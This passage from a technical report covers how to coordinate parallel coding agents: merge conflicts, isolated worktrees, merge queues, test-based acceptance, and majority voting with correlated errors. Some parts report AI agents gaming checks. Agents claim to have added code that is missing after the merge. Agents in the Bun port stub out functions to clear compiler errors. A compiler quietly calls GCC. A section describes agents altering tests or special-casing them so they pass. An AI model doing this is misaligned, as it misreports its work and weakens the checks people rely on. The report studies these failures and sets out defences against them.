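Khatua and colleagues compared these pairs with one agent that implemented both features. Their abstract gives an average success rate about 30% lower for pairs, but their detailed counts suggest a larger drop. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs. Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may cooperate better.

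Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts for most models but did not significantly improve success. In the task with the two optional parameters, the agents exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit, and did not settle what the code should do. One reported the wrong default value for the other's parameter, and neither noticed.

Some clean merges lost code. In one task, agent A reported that it had added functions for registering filters, while agent B rewrote a class in the same file. Git reported no conflicts, but A's functions were missing from the merged file, and the program failed when it tried to import one of them.

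Khatua and colleagues attribute the loss to B's rewrite, but the three-way rule should report a conflict if one branch rewrites a region where the other adds code. Alternatively, A's final change may never have contained the functions. In other runs, agents claimed to have added code that was absent after the merge. In either case, checking that the merged program contained each agent's expected functions would have caught the loss before the tests ran.

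### Assigning files to agents

A simple precaution is to give each agent its own files to edit. Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. A manager agent assigned files to other agents, which worked either in one shared folder or in separate worktrees. The benchmarks were Commit0-Lite, in which agents write Python libraries that must pass existing tests, and PaperBench, in which they write code to reproduce research papers.

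| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite score | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Several agents, assigned files, shared folder | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 |

Assigning files to agents in a shared folder helped a little on Commit0-Lite, where the libraries already had a clear file structure. On PaperBench, where the manager had to plan the structure itself, this approach did slightly worse than one agent. Separate worktrees did best on both benchmarks, which suggests that telling agents to stay out of each other's files is not enough.

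Even agents that obey such instructions can produce textual conflicts if their branches start from different commits. Subramanian and colleagues found that 79 of 167 conflicts (47.3%) were between pull requests that edited no files in common. Suppose agent B starts on Monday and edits a file of shared functions. On Wednesday someone else changes that file on the main branch, and on Friday agent A starts from the updated version and edits only the login page. The merge base of the two branches is Monday's commit, so Git treats Wednesday's change as part of A's branch, where it can conflict with B's edit.

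Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to rebuild the 79 pairs with only the agents' own edits on a common starting point. They succeeded with 48, all of which merged cleanly. An orchestrator can avoid this source of conflict by starting every agent from the same commit. File ownership still would not prevent the stale price, because the cache and the bulk update could easily be in different files.

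### Agreeing on interfaces before work starts

An interface contract states what the separate parts of a program must have in common, such as function names, inputs and the format of shared data. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much detail agents need by splitting each of 51 Python classes between two agents. A class is a group of functions, called methods, that share data. Each agent wrote half of the methods, and a program joined the halves without using Git. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed.

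| Description of the class | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full description with worked examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Full description without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Simplified, with no data formats named | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Method names and inputs only | 55.8 | 24.6 |

A more detailed description clearly improved the two agents' combined code. But it improved the single agent's code by about as much, so the single agent stayed about 30 points ahead.

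Chacón Sartori also made disagreement likely by telling one agent always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look values up by name. The single agent saw the code that set up the shared data, while the pair did not. In a follow-up that kept the opposing instructions but let every agent see that code, the pair still scored 15.7 points lower on average. The size of the gap may therefore be very different for agents with ordinary instructions.

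A contract can also help after the agents have finished. Chacón Sartori gave an additional agent two incompatible halves of a class and asked it to combine them. Its classes passed 52.7% of tests when it had only the method names and inputs, and 88.9% when it had the full description. Adding an automatic report of the conflicts made no difference with only the names and inputs, and reduced the score to 82.3% with the full description. However, a single agent that wrote the whole class from the full description scored 88.3%, so the merging agent may have gained little from the two halves.

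### A manager with isolated engineers

Geng and Neubig's system, CAID, combines planning in advance with separate worktrees. A manager agent first works out which parts of the program depend on which others. It assigns a part to an "engineer" agent only when everything that part depends on is already in the main branch. The manager gives parts with circular dependencies to the same engineer.

Each engineer writes its part in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits the result. The manager then tries to merge the commit into main. If there is a textual conflict, the engineer that made the commit brings the latest main into its worktree, resolves the conflict and resubmits. After each successful merge, the manager updates its plan and assigns the next part.

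The scores below are out of 100, and the last two columns compare CAID with a single agent.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | CAID | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PaperBench | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| GLM 4.7, PaperBench | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| GLM 4.7, Commit0-Lite | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9× | 1.6× |
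| MiniMax 2.5, PaperBench | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| MiniMax 2.5, Commit0-Lite | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8× | 2.5× |

The gains Geng and Neubig emphasise, about 26 and 15 points, are both for MiniMax 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 6 points on each benchmark. Every CAID run in the table took longer than the single agent, so working in parallel saved no time. Doubling the single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes lowered its score, which suggests the gains did not come only from doing more work.

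The result depends heavily on how the manager divides the task. Two runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on. Adding engineers doesn't always help. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

### Merge queues

A merge queue handles finished changes one at a time. It combines the first change with the latest main branch, runs the tests, and updates main only if they pass. It then tests the next change against the updated main. This catches changes that each pass against an older version of main but fail together.

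In the price example, if the cache were merged into main first, the queue would test the bulk update with the cache in place. A failure would suggest that combining the two changes caused the problem. The queue would catch the stale price only if a test read a price before and after a bulk update.

Merging changes one at a time can be slow. If each change needs a ten-minute test run, thirty finished changes take five hours to merge, however quickly the agents wrote them. CAID merges in a similar way, and Geng and Neubig identify this as one limit on its speed. Their comparisons change several parts of the system together, so they do not show how much one-at-a-time merging contributes to the scores.

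More checking before each merge makes runs take longer. Geng and Neubig had the manager review every engineer's code before merging instead of relying on the engineers' own checks. The share of tests passed on eight libraries rose from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the runs took 64% longer.

Making agents work one at a time is slower than queueing their finished changes. Subramanian and colleagues simulated one-at-a-time work on the histories of 97 repositories. It prevented agents from editing the same file at the same time, but the median project took 167.3% longer. Delaying only the work that a model predicted would overlap removed a median of 91.7% of the overlaps and added 65.0% to the time. The simulation assumes that agents would have made the same changes if they had started later, and many of the overlaps would not have caused a conflict.

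### Choosing which pairs to test first

An orchestrator can look for conflicts before changes reach the queue by test-merging them in pairs. For k changes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 changes make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Git can try a merge in memory without altering any agent's files. In the logs that Subramanian and colleagues examined, this took a median of 0.02 seconds, and 95% of merges took half a second or less. Even at half a second each, 1,225 merges would take about ten minutes, so they recommend checking every pair for textual conflicts where local merging is this fast.

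Choosing which pairs of branches to check first becomes useful when each check involves building the program and running a long test suite. Subramanian and colleagues trained models to rank pairs by their risk of a textual conflict, using information such as the age of each branch and the files changed since the merge base. They tested the models on 497 pairs from repositories not used for training. Checking the riskiest third found 81.2% of the conflicts with a simple statistical model and 82.9% with a more flexible one, whereas checking a random third would find about 33%.

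Much of this benefit doesn't require a trained model. Checking only whether both branches had changed any of the same files since their merge base ranked conflicting pairs above clean ones almost as well as the simple model did. Unlike a comparison of the agents' own edits, this check covers changes that a branch picked up from main.

Subramanian and colleagues tested these rankings only on textual conflicts, which Git already finds with little computation. The rankings may be less useful for semantic conflicts, where the changes can be in different files. Pairwise tests can also miss a failure that occurs only when three changes are combined, as Xia and colleagues point out, so the complete merged program still needs to be tested.

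## Using test suites to accept or reject work

A test compares what code does with an expected outcome, which comes from the test's oracle. The oracle can be a value that a programmer worked out by hand, a rule that every output must obey, or another program that does the same job.

When several agents attempt the same task, the orchestrator runs the same test suite on every candidate, discards those that fail and keeps one that passes. When agents divide a task, it runs the suite on the assembled program, and a failure means that one agent's part is wrong or that two parts do not fit together.

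In Geng and Neubig's CAID, each engineer agent runs the tests that import or mention the files it changed, and fixes any failures before submitting its work. These runs are short, and a failure points to a small amount of code, but the merged program still needs to be tested.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of $100 or more, and an agent writes code that gives the discount only above $100. Whether a test finds the mistake depends on the kind of test and on its inputs.

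| Kind of test | What it does | Does it find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Runs one function on its own | Only with an order of exactly $100 |
| Integration | Runs several parts together, such as basket, discount and payment | Only with an order of exactly $100, but it can also find a payment page that ignores the discount |
| Regression | Repeats a check that an earlier version passed | Only if an earlier version got this case right and someone kept a test for it |
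| Property-based | Generates many inputs and checks a general rule, such as "the discount never exceeds 10%" | No, because the wrong code obeys this rule |
| Differential | Gives two programs the same inputs and compares the outputs | Yes, if one input is $100 and the other program is right |

The categories overlap, since a regression test can also be a unit test. Property-based and differential tests don't require anyone to work out an expected value for each input, so a computer can run hundreds of thousands of them.

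Differential tests can help parallel agents split up debugging. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote Anthropic's C compiler over two weeks, for just under $20,000. At first there were many separate failing tests, so each agent could take a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files built with the new compiler, and the script could narrow it down further. Each agent could then look for a different bug.

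The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it was reported to have mistranslated 14 of 101 random C programs from one compiler-testing tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds such tools, followed up by running the second one in a loop and found 11 bugs, mostly in conversions between signed and unsigned numbers or between numbers of different sizes. A coding agent fixed each bug and added a regression test for it. The compiler then mistranslated none of about 200,000 random programs from each tool.

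Even this evidence is limited, because the two tools generate only a subset of C and a comparison cannot find a mistake that both compilers make. Two correct compilers may also disagree, because the C standard leaves the result of some programs undefined. Regehr's coding agent went badly wrong on one such program, and he had to discard its work.

### How far to trust a pass

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that pass, and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. The chance that a passing candidate is correct is

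tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, and the tests pass 95% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, 28.5 of the 30 correct ones and 7 of the 70 wrong ones pass on average, for a total of 35.5. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is 28.5 / 35.5 = 80.3%, so about one in five is wrong even though the tests reject 90% of wrong candidates.

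Changing one number at a time shows where effort pays off.

| Change | Passing candidates that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Tests pass every correct candidate | 81.1% |
| Tests pass 2% of wrong candidates, not 10% | 95.3% |
| 60% of candidates are correct, not 30% | 93.4% |
| 5% of candidates are correct, not 30% | 33.3% |

Reducing false accepts greatly improves the result, while removing every false reject barely changes it. A better agent also helps, even with the same tests.

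### Why more attempts do not make a pass more reliable

An orchestrator can keep generating candidates until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this produces a correct result. If a is the chance that one attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then N attempts end in a correct result with probability

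(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that the orchestrator picks at random among the candidates that pass. The first factor, the reliability of a pass, does not depend on the number of attempts, N, so it stays at 0.285 / 0.355 = 80.3% in the example. The second factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes, approaches 100% as N grows.

That holds for one task, or for many tasks of equal difficulty. A pass is less reliable when the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the tests stay the same, but agents solve half the tasks on 55% of attempts and the other half on 5%, which still averages 30%.

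| Attempts per task | Equal tasks: some candidate passes | Equal tasks: passing result is correct | Mixed tasks: some candidate passes | Mixed tasks: passing result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 80.3% | 35.5% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 80.3% | 97.7% | 63.4% |

The easy tasks soon have a passing candidate. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where two out of three passing candidates are wrong.

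In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in real programs. They had models write solutions to the short programming problems in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted solutions against much larger sets of tests for the same problems. For several weaker models, the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, and no number of attempts could close that gap.

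They also gave each correct result a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model when the penalty was high. The same pattern holds for the mixed tasks above, where the best number of attempts is two if the penalty for a wrong result is twice the value of a correct one.

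Later work complicates the claim that stronger models are safer to filter. Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass HumanEval's original tests and found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues measured something different, the share of passing solutions that are wrong, and found it higher for weak models. Iyengar nevertheless presents the newer result as a replication of that study.

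A strong model's passing solutions can be right more often than a weak model's, even when the tests catch a smaller share of its wrong solutions, because it produces fewer wrong ones. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong solutions pass. If every correct solution passes, about 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are right, against 97% of the strong model's. Because the false accept rate can differ between models, a developer who measures it with one model has to measure it again after switching to another.

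These are old models and small problems, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The formula does not depend on them. It implies that once a candidate has passed, further attempts at that task cannot improve the expected result, so the orchestrator can stop. Iyengar simulated this on competition programming problems, using each problem's published tests as the filter. Stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because the models never solved most of the problems.

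### Tests that reject correct work

The orchestrator can make up for false rejects by trying again only if some correct candidates pass, as the calculation above assumes. A test written alongside one particular fix can check for a function name or an error message that the task description never mentions, and then almost every correct solution fails. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether tests that reject every correct solution arise in practice.

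OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests which reject correct work are common even in a respected benchmark. The benchmark has 500 tasks from real open-source projects, and its tests come from changes made by the projects' developers. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The sample was not random, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed tasks found in the audit (at least 82) alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. In another audit that year, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

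False rejects also do more damage when there is only one candidate. In an example Iyengar gives from SWE-bench Verified, a language model served as the verifier and estimated how likely each code change was to be correct. A single attempt solved 32.5% of the tasks without the verifier, but 25.1% when the system submitted only changes rated at least 50% likely to be correct. The rate fell because there was no second attempt to replace a good change that the verifier had rejected.

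Tests that accept wrong work need more inputs or stricter checks. For example, a larger test set for HumanEval exposed wrong solutions that had passed the original tests. Tests that reject correct work need looser checks or a fuller task description. Making every test stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so a developer needs a sample of known correct and known wrong solutions to measure both.

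### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

Agents often write tests for their own code. These tests catch code that does something the agent did not intend, but they seldom catch the agent's misunderstanding of the task. An agent that reads "$100 or more" as "more than $100" will probably write a test that expects no discount at exactly $100, and its wrong code will pass. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people, and left open how their results would change with tests written by models.

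A quick way to check a new test is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. If it passes, it does not test the change. Xia and colleagues used this check to build their STALE benchmark from past changes to Django. Each change's tests had to fail on the starting code and pass once the developers' fix was applied. In one typical batch, about a third of the candidate pairs did not meet this requirement. In some cases, the starting code already contained part of the fix.

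A stronger safeguard is to have a person or another agent write the tests from the task description without seeing the code. An agent that runs on the same model as the one that wrote the code may misread the description in the same way, so tests from a human author or an existing suite are more independent.

### Altered tests and special cases

An agent told to make the tests pass can sometimes do so without doing the task, by changing the tests or writing code that handles only the cases they check. The agent is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Carlini's compiler could not produce the 16-bit start-up code that Linux needs on one type of processor within the size limit, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini reports this openly and calls it cheating, but a test that checked only whether Linux starts would have passed.

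The way an evaluator counts runs that pass by tampering can change a result considerably. Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass, and the trajectories show that 15 of them passed by tampering. The success rate is 60% if every pass counts, 45% if tampering counts as failure, and 53% if those 15 runs are excluded. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the evaluator used.

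Several defences are available, and they protect against different things.

The evaluator can restore the original test files before grading, as Xia and colleagues did for STALE. The same protection should cover the settings that determine which tests run. This protection doesn't help against code written to fit the tests.

If agents never see the final tests, they cannot write code to fit them. Hidden tests lose this value if the system reports their results and lets agents retry many times, because the system is then selecting candidates by those tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have found the false accepts if they had used the original tests both to choose and to score solutions. A project that filters candidates with one set of tests needs another set for the final check.

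Mutation testing roughly measures how thorough a test suite is. A program makes small deliberate changes to correct-looking code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version. If it changes "at least 100" to "above 100" in the discount code and every test still passes, the suite doesn't test an order of exactly $100. The measure is the share of altered versions that fail at least one test. It is rough because some changes don't affect behaviour, so no test could detect them.

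Mutation testing can be slow. Running a two-minute suite on 200 altered versions takes almost seven hours on one machine, so developers may want to restrict the alterations to the lines an agent changed. Mutation testing also cannot show that the expected values are right. If an agent has misread the discount rule and written thorough tests for its misreading, the suite will still score well.

### A large case: the port of Bun to Rust

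Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript or TypeScript. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors caused many of Bun's crashes. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate the Zig code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the outcome.

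Bun's existing test suite was the main way to judge whether the code was correct. The suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner first had agents write a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried it on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files, with about 64 working at once at the peak. None of the code worked at this stage, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner told the reviewer agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

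Once the program could start, the failing tests became the to-do list. The system ran about 100 test files at a time and saved the errors. For each failing test, one agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Some tests wrote gigabytes to disk or started thousands of processes, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had limited memory and processor use.

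Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the project began, the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running rather than being skipped, and merged a change that added about a million lines. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

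By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

| Difference between the versions | What users saw |
|---|---|
| Zig ran the code inside a certain check in every build, but Rust removed it from release builds | Live page updates failed in some web projects, although debug builds worked |
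| The Zig code ignored an odd last byte in some text, but the Rust code stopped the program | A crash on reading that text |
| A placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Failures in very large projects |
| The Rust code processed colour markers after inserting a package name, not before | A stray letter, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

All four had got past more than a million checks. They appeared only under unusual conditions that the tests did not reproduce, such as a project with hundreds of thousands of file names. The total of 19 is a minimum, because it includes only the regressions that someone had noticed by then.

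Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same test suite had missed the many bugs in the Zig version, so passing it could not show that a million new lines were correct. Kelley created Zig and is on poor terms with the Bun project, but the objection is serious. The tests had less to establish in the port, where they only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, and they could show this for the behaviour they covered. But a bug they had missed in Zig could carry over into Rust, and at least one did. The agents copied an off-by-one error, which caused a crash once the lower limit on file names exposed it. Besides running the tests, Sumner had two reviewer agents check each change, and he read much of the code himself.

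Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also claimed some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that the team skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. An edit can be legitimate. For example, one test expected Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully. A reviewer would have to compare each changed test with the original and decide whether the old expectation was still right.

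The port was soon tested more widely through ordinary use. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the program. Few users seem to have noticed the change, which is some evidence that the port handles common tasks correctly but little evidence about rare ones.

Bun can also be checked with tests that other people wrote, because it aims to be compatible with Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript that has its own test suite. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the version released in August passed 403 of 415 Node.js tests for web connections, but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. These tests measure compatibility with Node.js, so a failure may come from a feature that Bun never had rather than a mistake in the port.

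After the merge, the team also began running Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, around the clock on automatically generated inputs. By July the parsers had processed 100 billion inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

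## Voting on one answer and the problem of shared errors

Short factual answers seldom come with a test suite, but if several agents have answered the same question, the orchestrator can return the most common answer. This is called majority voting, although the winner may have less than half the votes when more than two answers are possible. If three of eight agents give the right answer, it wins when the other five each make a different mistake, but loses by five votes to three when they all make the same one.

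### Grouping and weighting answers

Before counting votes, code has to extract each agent's final answer and decide which answers match. Suppose five agents report a company's revenue as "$4.2 billion", "4,200 million dollars", "USD 4.2bn", "$4.1 billion" and "$4.1 billion". If the code compares the exact text, $4.1 billion wins with two votes. If it first converts every answer to a number of dollars, $4.2 billion wins by three to two. Names and descriptions are harder to convert, so a developer may need a list of aliases or a model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Either method can wrongly group different answers, as can happen in record matching.

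Extracting the answer from a model's response can also go wrong. Chen (2026) compared 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and at first used a program that misread the answers of wordy models. Correcting the program changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. In a vote, the same fault would miscount that model's answers.

Confidence-weighted voting counts some votes more than others. If yᵢ is agent i's answer and wᵢ is the weight of its vote, each possible answer a gets the score

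score(a) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the agents for which yᵢ = a

and the answer with the highest score wins. Equal weights give an ordinary majority vote. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used the weight 1 + 1/(H + 0.1) in a mathematics competition. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model put most of its probability on one next token and high when it spread the probability over many. An attempt with an entropy of 0.1 gets a weight of 6, and one with an entropy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2, so one confident attempt counts as much as three hesitant ones.

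### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made voting a standard method for language models with *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 outputs per question with some randomness, and counted how often each final answer appeared. For arithmetic, they took the first number after "The answer is" as the final answer.

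Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure is for a single output in which the model always chose the most likely next token. With UL2-20B, a much weaker model, accuracy rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, and both models are now obsolete.

Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for its length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for all the outputs. Without the length adjustment, the score fell to 59.9%. On the BrowseComp questions described earlier, however, the attempt with the highest self-reported confidence was right far more often than the majority answer. A developer therefore has to check, on questions with known answers, whether an agent's confidence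 is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem has three premises:

- There are two possible answers, and one is right.
- Every voter has the same chance p of being wrong, and p is below one half.
- The voters' errors are independent.

Under these premises, the chance of a wrong majority falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

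Hₙ(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of wrong votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are wrong.

If nine voters each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least five of them err. Exactly five err in 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴ = 1.65% of cases, exactly six in 0.28%, and seven or more in 0.03%, for a total of 1.96%. The second premise matters as much as the third. If each voter errs 60% of the time, the majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time, so voting gives a worse result than a single voter.

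### Adding a shared failure

Agents that read the same outdated web page do not err independently. Krishnamaneni models this with nine agents that vote yes or no. With probability q a shared failure occurs, such as a false source that all nine have used. Each agent errs with probability p in ordinary cases and with a higher probability r during a shared failure. Within each of these two conditions, the errors are independent. The chance of a wrong majority is then

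(1 − q) Hₙ(p) + q Hₙ(r)

With q = 10%, p = 20% and r = 80%, this gives 0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%. Adding voters barely helps after that point:

| Voters | Wrong majority, no shared failure | Wrong majority, shared failure in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 1.96% | 11.57% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

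Adding voters cancels out the agents' individual mistakes but makes the majority almost certain to be wrong during a shared failure. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result: with unlimited voters, the majority is wrong as often as shared conditions push the voters' error rate above one half. If a shared failure leaves the error rate below one half, adding voters still helps, but more slowly. If r were 40% instead of 80%, nine voters would produce a wrong majority 4.4% of the time, and more voters would bring this towards zero.

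A common shorthand for the loss is the effective number of votes,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand are worth about ten. The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, so it doesn't reveal how often every voter is wrong at once. Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine that rate for three or more models. For example, three models that each err half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

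### Which votes to check

An orchestrator that can verify only some results might choose the close votes. The table applies Krishnamaneni's formulas to each possible vote, again with p = 20% and q = 10%.

| Vote | Majority wrong if r = 80% | Majority wrong if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

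When r is 80%, the closest votes are the least reliable. When r is 90%, a shared failure from an incorrect source produces a unanimous wrong vote 39% of the time, and almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

The expected gain from checking a vote is the majority's error rate for that vote minus the verifier's error rate. Krishnamaneni compares three ways to allocate the same number of checks, enough to cover every 5–4 and 6–3 vote, or about a quarter of cases. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time, and its verdict replaces the majority's.

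| Rule | Final error if r = 80% | Final error if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check by expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

At 80%, ranking by expected gain selects the same close votes. At 90%, it selects the unanimous votes first, then the 5–4 votes. Checking only close votes at 90% does worse than checking at random.

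These votes are synthetic. Krishnamaneni calculated the probabilities of all 512 possible combinations of nine votes without using a language model. The calculation shows that checking close votes can be the wrong policy, but not how often this is true for real agents. To find out, a developer would have to compare a sample of finished cases, including unanimous ones, with trusted answers.

The verifier also needs evidence different from the voters', because reviewer agents can have the same blind spots as the agents they review. If the verifier always errs during a shared failure, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than checking none.

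### Passing counts up a hierarchy

A large system may have branch leaders that each collect votes from a few agents and report to a root orchestrator. Suppose three leaders each have three agents, and the agents vote on whether a claim is true:

| Branch | Yes votes | Branch majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Total | 4 of 9 | Two of three branches say yes |

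Two of the three branches have a yes majority, although five of the nine agents voted no. If each leader passes up its count of yes votes instead of the majority answer, the root adds 2 + 2 + 0 and correctly finds only four yes votes, while still receiving three messages rather than nine. In Krishnamaneni's model, passing only the branch majorities raises the error from 1.96% to 3.02% without shared failures, and from 11.57% to 12.42% with them.

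Counts reproduce the vote of all the agents, but that vote can give too much weight to agents that repeat each other. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a rule that gives each family of related models one vote, for models that read images as well as text. Suppose five agents run on one model and always agree, while two other models have one agent each. If each model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, the first model's five votes always win, so the result is right 80% of the time. Giving each model one vote raises this to 89.6%. A root that has the counts and knows which model or source each agent used can apply either rule.

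### How often real models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known large measurement of shared errors. The paper counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% at random.

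Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

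Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of about 12,000 benchmark questions, and that on one of those questions they all chose the same option. The models may have been right on that question if its key is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a flawed question in its own set, with an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

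Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured yes-or-no verdicts instead. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which accepted or rejected claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated a "latent" correlation, which assumes each verdict depends on whether a hidden score falls above or below a cut-off, and measures how closely two models' scores move together. This correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. Its median was 1.00 between repeated samples from one model, so asking the same model three times gained almost nothing.

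In their simplest model, unlimited voters who are each right with probability a still give a wrong majority with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

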